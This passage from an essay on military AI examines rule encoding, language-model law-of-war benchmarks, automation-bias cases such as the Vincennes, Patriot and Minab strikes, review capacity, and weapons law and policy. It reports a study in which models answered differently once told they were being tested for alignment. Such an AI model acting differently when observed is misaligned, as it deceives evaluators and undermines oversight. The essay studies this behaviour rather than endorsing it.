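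Logicians have a tidy way to handle exceptions once someone has thought of them. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in *defeasible deontic logic*. Deontic logic deals with what is permitted, required or forbidden. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion can give way to a stronger one. A strict rule always holds when its conditions are met, while a defeasible rule holds unless a conflicting rule with a higher rank also applies. For the convoy, an engineer could write:

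- *r*₁: if it is an enemy convoy, attacking it is permitted.
- *r*₂: if the convoy is carrying prisoners, attacking it is forbidden.
- *r*₂ > *r*₁, so the second rule wins when both apply.

The engineer can add *r*₂ without changing *r*₁, and an inspector can see which rule prevailed and why. Asimov's laws are ranked in a similar way, but here the engineer can keep adding exceptions. Someone still has to anticipate that there may be prisoners, and a sensor has to detect them under a canvas roof.

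The better reply is to use narrower rules. Arkin told the interviewer Weng that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". His claim is most plausible for rules that only forbid, such as no-strike lists. An army records the coordinates of hospitals, schools and dams, and the software blocks the release of a weapon if the predicted blast would touch any of them. The software does not have to recognise patients or weigh their lives against the value of destroying a launcher.

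In an unforeseen case, a rule against striking listed places is usually too strict. If a hospital closes and the enemy moves in, the army cannot strike the building until someone updates the list. But the list protects only the places on it. A clinic that opened in a school basement last week is not on it, and an officer who sees no warning on the screen may assume the building is safe to hit. The strike on the school in Minab shows how important it is to keep records current.

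### How well do language models judge the law of war?

Language models offer a way to avoid writing a formula for every case, since they have been trained on legal manuals and many court judgments. When researchers tested them on the law of war in 2025 and 2026, the models did very well at recognising rules but considerably less well at acting on them. The tests used different models and scoring, so only this broad pattern is informative.

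The simplest test is whether a model will refuse a plainly illegal request. For *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 such requests based on the 161 rules of customary law that the ICRC has catalogued. One asked how to disguise fighters as civilians. The eight models tested each refused between 88.8 and 100 per cent of the requests, although more technical wording and requests for computer code exposed weaknesses. A weapon would need to pass harder tests, because few commanders openly state that they want to break the law.

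*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models know the rules. Language models turned passages from US military documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions, which people then checked. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had the highest average, 95.4 per cent, and the lowest published score was 81.1 per cent. Even the better models scored lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

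One of the questions describes an attack that is likely to kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct option restates the proportionality rule. The other two are that any civilian death is unacceptable and that civilian deaths do not matter. A model can choose correctly without assessing whether 15 deaths are too many, which is what the commander needs to know.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required models to propose what to do in 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. It scored the share of legal constraints that each model's plan respected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent, and three small models between 31 and 38.5 per cent. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites another 27 per cent. Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints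 also respected more of them. The main problem therefore seems to have been failing to notice that a rule applied, which fits Sharkey's argument rather well.

The small models matter most for weapons because a vehicle or a large drone could carry a computer able to run them. When Li and colleagues compressed one of them further, from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, its score fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. The small models also took between 17 and 31 seconds on average to decide on a gaming laptop, and a drone on its final approach might hit something in that time.

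The large models' scores also call for caution, because three of the nine models tested did the grading, using checklists written by military lawyers. Even if the 92 per cent figure is right, an army would be unlikely to keep a planner whose proposals broke about one in twelve legal constraints.

Drinkall's experiment ran 90 simulated crises. In each, a single model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini 2.5 chose at least one of these in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

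Those percentages sound worse than they are, because each simulation involved up to 252 actions. A model choosing at random would have picked about 42 strikes on civilian targets, while Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough to be left to choose alone. A rule that removed the hospital and the refugee camp from the list of possible targets would have prevented those strikes without requiring any judgement from the model.

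Related research suggests the same. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on human rights law and found overall scores between 0.339 and 0.577 out of 1. *Judge AI* (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment modelled on a case from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strongly precedent favoured one side. GPT-4o behaved more like law students, who tend to follow precedent, than like judges, who were more influenced by sympathy. A system that follows rules in this way might be good at applying a no-strike list but bad at noticing that a convoy rule should not cover prisoners. The judges are not an obvious ideal either, because a defendant's likeability should not change how the law is applied.

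A model may also judge differently when it knows it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war under various forecasts. Adding one sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. In most models, the sentence also changed the factor that mattered most from the chance of success to civilian deaths. The experiment concerned starting wars, not choosing targets, but it gives good reason to distrust a high score on any test whose purpose the model has been told. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests models more subtly, by describing the same strike twice with the two countries swapped and comparing the legal verdicts.

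Stronger models have come out since these tests, and they would probably score higher. That would help a legal adviser at headquarters more than a drone, which needs a model small and fast enough to run on board.

### Rules that limit people as well as machines

The same coded rule can replace a person's judgement or limit it, depending on what happens when an attack passes its checks. If the drone near the clinic then fires automatically, the people who wrote the rule have decided in advance to attack a vehicle they had never seen. If passing the checks only allows the operator to fire, the operator still has to decide whether to attack, and the rule prevents them from attacking the clinic, even by mistake.

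Arkin's governor could work either way, but he designed it for robots that fire by themselves. In a paper for the United Nations, Arkin argues that a person is still in the loop at the highest level, because someone gives the robot its mission and the robot may use lethal force only in support of that mission. He says the same is true of soldiers, but an army expects a soldier who reaches the clinic to reconsider whether the order still makes sense.

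*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to run rules of engagement, mission plans and the commander's intent as software clauses reviewed by a legal officer. Some classes of attack would go ahead only if separate checks belonging to several officers all allowed them, so a single faulty or hacked component could not authorise a strike. The software would apply judgement that the commander had recorded earlier, though the paper describes this as applying the commander's judgement to each engagement at machine speed. Recorded judgement is valuable as a limit but much more doubtful as a substitute for looking at the target. The paper's example of an enforced mission plan is a search-and-rescue drone, and lethal autonomous weapons are left to a later paper.

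Once rules bind commanders as well as machines, it matters who writes them. Anthropic put conditions on what the US military could do with its models, while defence officials insisted on "any lawful use" without limits set by a company. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) objects that this phrase is only as protective as the government's reading of the law. The officials still have a point, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. In *Collaboration without over reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn of a related danger, that the popular demand for military AI to be "lawful by design" could lead states to rely too heavily on industry for a duty that belongs to states.

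Whoever writes the rules also has to decide who can switch them off. A limit that operators can lift alone will do little to restrain them when they are angry or hurried. But if nobody can lift it, an enemy who learns the rule can park a launcher beside a listed clinic and shell a town from there, and the weapon won't attack the launcher even where the law would allow it. Arkin proposes an override that leaves a record for military lawyers. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the lawyers reading the record and on commanders punishing people who misuse the override.

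## Does a person who approves a strike control it?

An override is useful only to someone who can tell when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Oliverio, she said that the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a system's recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several systems would notice a wrong recommendation before it did harm.

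Mysyshyn was talking about AI, but automated systems put people in the same position decades ago, and investigators have studied some of those cases in detail.

### The airliner over the Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft but did not fire by itself. The captain, Will Rogers, approved the missile launch.

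The system's recordings show an airliner climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told Rogers that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and one reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had left the equipment set to listen at Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had taken off, and the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there.

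Rogers also knew that the ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and that the aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first considered the aircraft a possible threat.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the incident. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit that expectation. The display made this mistake easier because it showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so the crew had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

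The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. The comparison is not entirely fair because the Sides was not in the gunfight, but it shows that an officer could reach the right answer from the available data.

Rogers had full authority to hold fire and a few minutes to use it. A rule requiring a person to approve each attack would have changed nothing, because the ship already followed one. Aegis measured the altitude correctly, but that doesn't mean it should have decided alone, because establishing that an aircraft is an airliner is much harder than measuring its altitude.

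### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait trusted the system's mistaken output and shot down a British Tornado returning to its base. Both of the Tornado's crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the very broad criteria for one. The battery sent a radio query to check whether the object was friendly and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The crew could not easily check with anyone else, since their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They believed a missile was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide.

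The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system. It had prepared them to recognise general types of threat, but not false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the computer displayed a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer's order seemed to be a cautious intermediate step, but under those settings it amounted to approving the attack.

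A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and reported in 2005. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic, that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also noted that about 4,000 friendly aircraft had flown for every enemy missile. When threats are that rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that the system mistakes more friendly aircraft for threats than there are missiles.

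### The alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

Petrov had helped write the instructions for the system and knew it was new and imperfect. He also expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The protocol was to rely on the computer, but staff who checked other sensor data told him they could see no missiles. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors within about five minutes. He later told the BBC that he could not be sure until 23 minutes had passed, by which time the missiles would have landed.

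Soviet investigators found that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. Petrov's superiors praised him, then reprimanded him for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm.

Petrov's case is often cited as proof that a human in the loop prevents disasters, but it is better evidence about what makes a refusal possible. He was not in charge of any weapons. He reported to people who could have asked for more evidence, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. He also told The Washington Post that he had thought the odds of the alarm being real were about even. He was able to report a false alarm because he understood how the machine worked, had evidence that didn't come from its warning, and didn't need anyone else's permission. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little of this, and only a minute to decide.

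### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Early reports often called it a girls' school. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers and seven parents. Other counts are higher, including the 168 deaths reported by Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

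The missiles hit the building that planners had targeted. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile aimed at the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Iran had refused to let the investigators into the country, but they used satellite images, video and dozens of interviews.

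The best-supported explanation is that the target record was out of date. According to preliminary findings reported in March and summarised by Crust News, Central Command took the school's coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that treated the school as one of the compound's buildings. Nobody had updated the entry after a wall was built between the school and the compound about ten years earlier. The change was easy to see from above. The school had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Someone had also recorded in a note that the site was a school, but the military missed it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

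Human checks could have caught the mistake at several points. Analysts can compare new satellite photographs with old ones to look for changes, but it was unclear in March whether anyone had requested such a review of the site, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Without that review, someone who saw only the old information had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

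In July, three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If the sources are right, the software correctly warned that the intelligence was old, and people overrode it.

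The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021.

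In the most recent account, however, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed "overreliance on AI" as well as flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery, according to Crust News. Advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth had told staff to hold the investigation's report until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest.

These accounts are compatible. "Overreliance" describes how people used the software. It might mean that staff assumed a list of targets was up to date because Maven, the platform they used to plan strikes, displayed it neatly on a map. It doesn't mean that a model mistook a playground for a barracks, and none of these accounts describes such a mistake. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the evidence supports blaming an old record and skipped checks, though outsiders cannot yet measure how much AI contributed.

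The investigation has been slow. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. A US official told CNN that the internal investigation was meant to replace that review. Investigators had given their findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

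This makes it hard to say who controlled the strike. One person may have neglected the database record in 2016, another may have copied it into a target list, and a third may have approved the list ten years later. The UN mission thought the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither judgement depends on whether an AI was involved. The officer who gave the final approval might have had hours to think and still seen nothing on the screen to indicate that the target was a school.

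### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not warn them, or to follow a wrong recommendation when other evidence contradicts it.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people use an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Some students had only their instruments, which were always right. Others also had an aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them it could fail. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, about 65 per cent of responses followed it, although the instruments showed it was wrong.

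Training does not reliably solve the problem. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, professional airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire and shut the engine down, although their other instruments showed nothing unusual. Many later remembered seeing signs of fire that had not been present. The crew of the Vincennes had likewise reported a descent that their own system did not show.

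Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, brought this research into the debate about military decision aids. In a 2004 paper, she warned that operators doing time-critical work may stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has proposed a solution. She argued for leaving higher-level decisions to people where conditions change quickly and the aid cannot be perfectly reliable. In related experiments, she and Stephanie Guerlain had Navy personnel supervise simulated Tomahawk missiles that could change targets in flight. The operators handled 8 or 12 reasonably well but did worse with 16. The software in these studies is now outdated, but people's attention has not improved since then.

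Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how they described the adviser, including how well tested they said it was.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was highest among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that makes officers comfortable with AI could therefore make them worse at checking it. But the participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, with no lives at stake. The result is good evidence about how trust varies with knowledge, but much weaker evidence about how often an officer would approve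 a bad strike.

In two experiments with more than 500 people, also published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues made the task more like targeting. They first showed participants pictures of civilians and of the destruction that drone strikes cause, and asked them to treat the simulation as real. Participants then briefly saw images marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, and had to remember which symbol had gone with a particular image and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each choice at random.

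Participants reversed their decision in most cases where the robot disagreed. According to the University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first choices to about 50 per cent on their final ones. The images were deliberately hard to remember, which gave people a reason to doubt themselves. An effect this large therefore probably would not carry over to an analyst who studies a photograph for half an hour, though it might carry over to someone who has 20 seconds.

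Other research suggests that the bias depends partly on the system's design. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to make decisions about healthy meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who were given a suggestion with an explanation, but they also liked their systems less. An army that chose software based on what its officers liked might therefore choose a system that leaves them more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

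Adding a person can also worsen the results of a machine that performs well alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where the people alone were better than the AI. An approval requirement is therefore valuable when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, such as that a school has opened near the target.

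### How much review can a fast campaign afford?

The pace of modern targeting seems to make careful review impossible. American forces reportedly hit roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. An army that carries out 1,000 strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds.

But 86 seconds is the gap between strikes, not the time available to review each one, because several people can work at once. If each strike takes one person 30 minutes to review, 1,000 strikes take 500 hours. Finishing that in a day requires about 21 reviewers working at all times, or 63 people in three eight-hour shifts. The 30 minutes and the even spacing are assumptions for illustration, and a real campaign would have peaks that needed more people. Still, a military with more than 100,000 Maven users could find a few hundred qualified reviewers if its leaders thought the job was important.

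Having enough reviewers helps only if they reject wrong targets. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a model searches 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other 9,900 objects. It therefore flags 90 real targets and 99 wrong ones, so more than half of its flags are false.

The table compares two groups of reviewers. Both approve every real target, but they differ in how many of the false flags they reject.

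| | Reviewers reject 80% of false flags | Reviewers reject 20% of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets approved | 90 | 90 |
| False flags rejected | About 79 | About 20 |
| False flags approved | About 20 | About 79 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 18% | 47% |

The software is the same in both columns, and a person approved every target. Automation bias alone could turn the first group into the second, which would add about 59 wrongly approved targets. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds checking that Lavender's targets were men. They would have had little chance of catching its mistakes this way, since most of the people it wrongly marked were presumably men too.

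The share of false flags is high largely because real targets are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were real targets, the same model would find 900 of them and wrongly flag 90 others, so only 9 per cent of its flags would be false. As an army hits the obvious targets, real targets become rarer among the objects that remain, and a growing share of the model's recommendations can be wrong even if its error rates stay the same.

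Published accuracy figures are too crude for this calculation. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60 per cent accurate at identifying objects, and less than 30 per cent accurate in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were 84 per cent accurate. The software has very likely improved since. But even with a current accuracy figure, a commander could not predict how many objects it would wrongly flag as targets, because that also depends on how many real targets are present.

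A second reviewer helps only if they can notice what the first one missed. In the example, if two reviewers each reject 80 per cent of false flags and their mistakes are independent, only about 4 of the 99 false flags get through. If the second reviewer looks at the same outdated photograph and makes the same mistakes as the first, about 20 get through. A school wrongly marked as a barracks in the database could pass every review that relies on that database.

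### Two accounts of meaningful control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted this control over each attack and set out three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

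The requirement for a positive action is the easiest to meet and the least informative about control. Rogers took a positive action, and so did whoever launched the missiles at Minab. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote in a 2016 paper for Article 36 that pressing a fire button in response to a computer's indications, without clarity or awareness, is not enough. Control therefore depends mostly on the requirement for adequate information, but "adequate" can be read in many ways. An army could call a database entry and a satellite photograph adequate, and only later find that they were ten years old.

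In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined control more precisely, using two conditions, neither of which requires a person to press a button.

*Tracking* means that the system, including the people and procedures around it, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If commanders have a reason not to attack schools, the system should behave differently when a military building becomes a school. One can test this by changing the fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. In Minab, the target list did not change when the building became a school.

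*Tracing* means that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. Signing a strike order does not meet this condition if the person who signed did not know how old the data was. The condition is meant to address the responsibility gap.

On this account, a person can approve a strike without the strike being under meaningful human control. A weapon can also be under meaningful human control without a person approving each strike. A ship's automatic gun could meet the standard if it reliably held fire for friendly aircraft, and if the commander who switched it on understood its limits and accepted responsibility for its use. The account explains much better than the idea of a human in the loop why the Patriot's operators had so little control over a system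 they were supposedly supervising, though campaigners who want a person to approve every attack may find it too permissive.

The tracking condition is weak because people in the same chain of command can have conflicting reasons. A commander may want the launcher destroyed quickly, while a lawyer wants another hour of surveillance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the *relevant moral* reasons, but someone still has to decide which those are. Their conditions also describe a whole organisation, so they are hard for an inspector to use to judge whether a particular headquarters controls its strikes.

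### Measures that an inspector could check

An army could keep records based on both accounts, and an outsider with the right clearance could examine them. No single measure proves that a person exercised control, but a bad result on one would be strong evidence that they didn't.

| Measure | What to check | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the reviewer had the evidence open before deciding | Approvals cluster at a few seconds, whatever the target |
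| Independent evidence | Whether a recent source, not derived from the original record, confirms what the target is | Every source leads back to one old database entry |
| Power to refuse | Whether the reviewer can stop the strike without a superior's consent or a penalty | Superiors routinely overrule refusals or punish the people who make them |
| Limits on area and duration | How far and how long the weapon can search after launch, and how fast civilians can enter that area | The commander's information expires before the weapon does |
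| Recorded refusals | How often reviewers say no, why, and whether they were right | Nobody refuses, even when testers insert false targets |

Review time is the easiest thing to measure and to fake, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it. It is more useful as a minimum, because nobody can compare two satellite photographs and check a no-strike list in 20 seconds. Thirty minutes makes those checks possible but does not mean the officer did them.

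Independent evidence would probably have helped the most in Minab. The Decoder cites an LA Times report in which targeting experts suggest that software could compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. This would help people refuse a strike, but if officials really did bypass the warnings they already had, the software would have to do more than display a warning. The platform could block the strike until a named officer supplied a recent image or wrote down why none was necessary.

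A written reason would also help with tracing. If planners override 400 warnings in a week by writing "urgent", their commander can see, before a missile hits the wrong building, that the check has failed.

An officer who expects a reprimand for every delay has less power to refuse a strike, even if the software includes a button for it. Petrov was reprimanded over his log, which would hardly have encouraged the next officer to reject an alarm. An army could treat a refusal in good faith as normal work, even when the target later turns out to have been real. Otherwise, reviewers will learn that they share the blame for approving a wrong target but bear it alone for rejecting a real one.

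Limits on area and duration matter most for weapons that nobody can call back. If a commander has checked a valley for civilians and expects the information to stay accurate for 20 minutes, the weapon should stop searching after 20 minutes.

A low refusal rate could mean either that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody is checking them. Testers could find out which by inserting false targets, much as airport security staff sometimes see images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens. Given 50 false targets, the careful reviewers from the example above would reject about 40, and the compliant group about 10. The test must run on a system that cannot pass a false target to a real weapon, and reviewers must not be able to tell that it is a test.

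### The cost in speed

One obvious objection to long reviews is that the target may escape. A launcher that fires and drives off within ten minutes will be gone before a 30-minute review ends, and the rockets it fires the next day may kill people. An army that checks every strike thoroughly could also lose to an enemy that skips the checks. Mysyshyn told the commission that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and soldiers who benefit from that speed will not want to give it up.

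The objection is weak for fixed targets. The building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so planners could have checked it a month before the war and again the day before without delaying any missile. Many targets in the first hours of a planned campaign are also fixed and can be reviewed during preparation. This mostly requires more staff. Adding 63 reviewers would offset only a small part of the staff savings from Maven in US Army exercises, though an exercise is not the same as 1,000 strikes a day.

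Moving targets are harder to check because there is less time. Staff can identify schools and clinics near likely launch sites in advance and keep a drone overhead. They can then spend the few remaining minutes on what may have changed, such as who is standing next to the launcher. Sometimes even that will take too long, and the commander will have to choose between losing the target and attacking with less evidence. The choice should depend on what the target is about to do. A launcher with rockets raised towards a town justifies more haste than a parked truck that might belong to a militia.

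Nobody has time to review each shot against incoming missiles, so the measures have to apply earlier, to the criteria the crew load, the area the system covers and how long it stays in automatic mode. The Patriot crews had weak versions of these safeguards in 2003. Their system used overly broad criteria to identify missiles, although the sky was full of friendly aircraft and the Iraqi air force was not flying.

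The measures do slow armies down somewhat, and in some cases people on the side that adopts them will die as a result. But a large part of the speed that armies gain from AI comes from faster searching, sorting and paperwork, and they can keep that. They would give up the time they save by not checking. A building that has stood for ten years can usually wait half an hour for a check, so if a commander cannot spare that time, the problem is too few reviewers.

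## What human control do law and military policy require?

The law of war places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Most countries accepted these duties in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. No treaty expressly requires a person to approve each attack, and none sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, and governments have discussed the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014.

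### Duties on the people who plan attacks

Article 57 of the protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on these weapons (the GGE on LAWS), governments provisionally agreed that the law of war imposes obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines".

They disagree about what a person must do to meet those obligations. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to spend six hours searching a valley for tanks. On one view, the commander meets the obligations at launch by checking the valley for civilians, confirming that tanks are military objects and judging that the likely harm is acceptable. Article 57 does not require anyone to look at each tank, and an artillery officer shelling the same valley does not see every target either.

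On the other view, nobody can verify a target or weigh the harm without knowing what is around the target at the time of the attack. If a bus pulls in behind a tank in the fifth hour of a mission, the commander has not considered that attack. The law would then already require either enough control to make a fresh judgement or a shorter mission.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as one attack. One decision is enough if the whole mission is a single attack, but somebody has to decide up to 20 times if each strike is a separate attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and sets no limit on their duration or area.

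The expert group's draft is compatible with both views. It describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as needed to comply with the law, then lists measures that states "should" take. In September 2026, Turkey said that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. At an earlier meeting, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow for such control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise, a government might argue that software can provide the control.

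Turkey is probably right that the law does not require constant supervision. If it did, fire-and-forget missiles and most artillery would be unlawful, and no government accepts that. But a commander can hardly verify a target with outdated information. Existing law therefore seems to limit how long and how far a weapon may search, while leaving each commander to work out the limit.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

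Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the Pentagon's rules require similar reviews. Turkey told the expert group that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

Legal reviews worked well for weapons that stayed the same. Lawyers could have examined the Fido torpedo just once, because its circuits were fixed. A drone with a learned model can behave like a different weapon after engineers retrain it, and a review that covered tanks in open country may reveal very little about how the drone performs in a village. The expert group's draft recommends a new review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. It also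 recommends realistic simulations and measures against automation bias.

The draft presents these recommendations as additions to states' legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, wanted that wording deleted so that the whole list could become law. Even if the list were binding, each state would still review its own weapons. The draft only encourages states to share their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, so outsiders would rarely know what the lawyers had examined.

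Reviewers also approve a weapon for general use, not for any particular attack. Tomahawk missiles, for example, would pass almost any review, but they hit the school in Minab.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The United States has the most detailed public policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the November 2012 version. Its central rule is that the armed services must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

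The rule governs a weapon's design and doesn't require a separate human judgement before each strike. Before a weapon enters development, officials check that it allows for human judgement in "the envisioned planning and employment processes". A commander could therefore exercise that judgement while planning the mission, hours before the weapon finds a target.

The directive's other requirements are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more operator input. After the first round of operational tests, any change to the software requires further testing to confirm it has not weakened critical safety features.

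The directive also requires controls that make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Controls like that might have prevented the Patriot launch that killed Nathan White. Operators must also get feedback on the system's status and have a clear way to switch its functions on and off.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Each time, the officials check the legal review, the safety measures and the state of testing.

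Several kinds of weapon do not need these approvals, as the table shows.

| Weapon | Two rounds of senior approval? | Reason |
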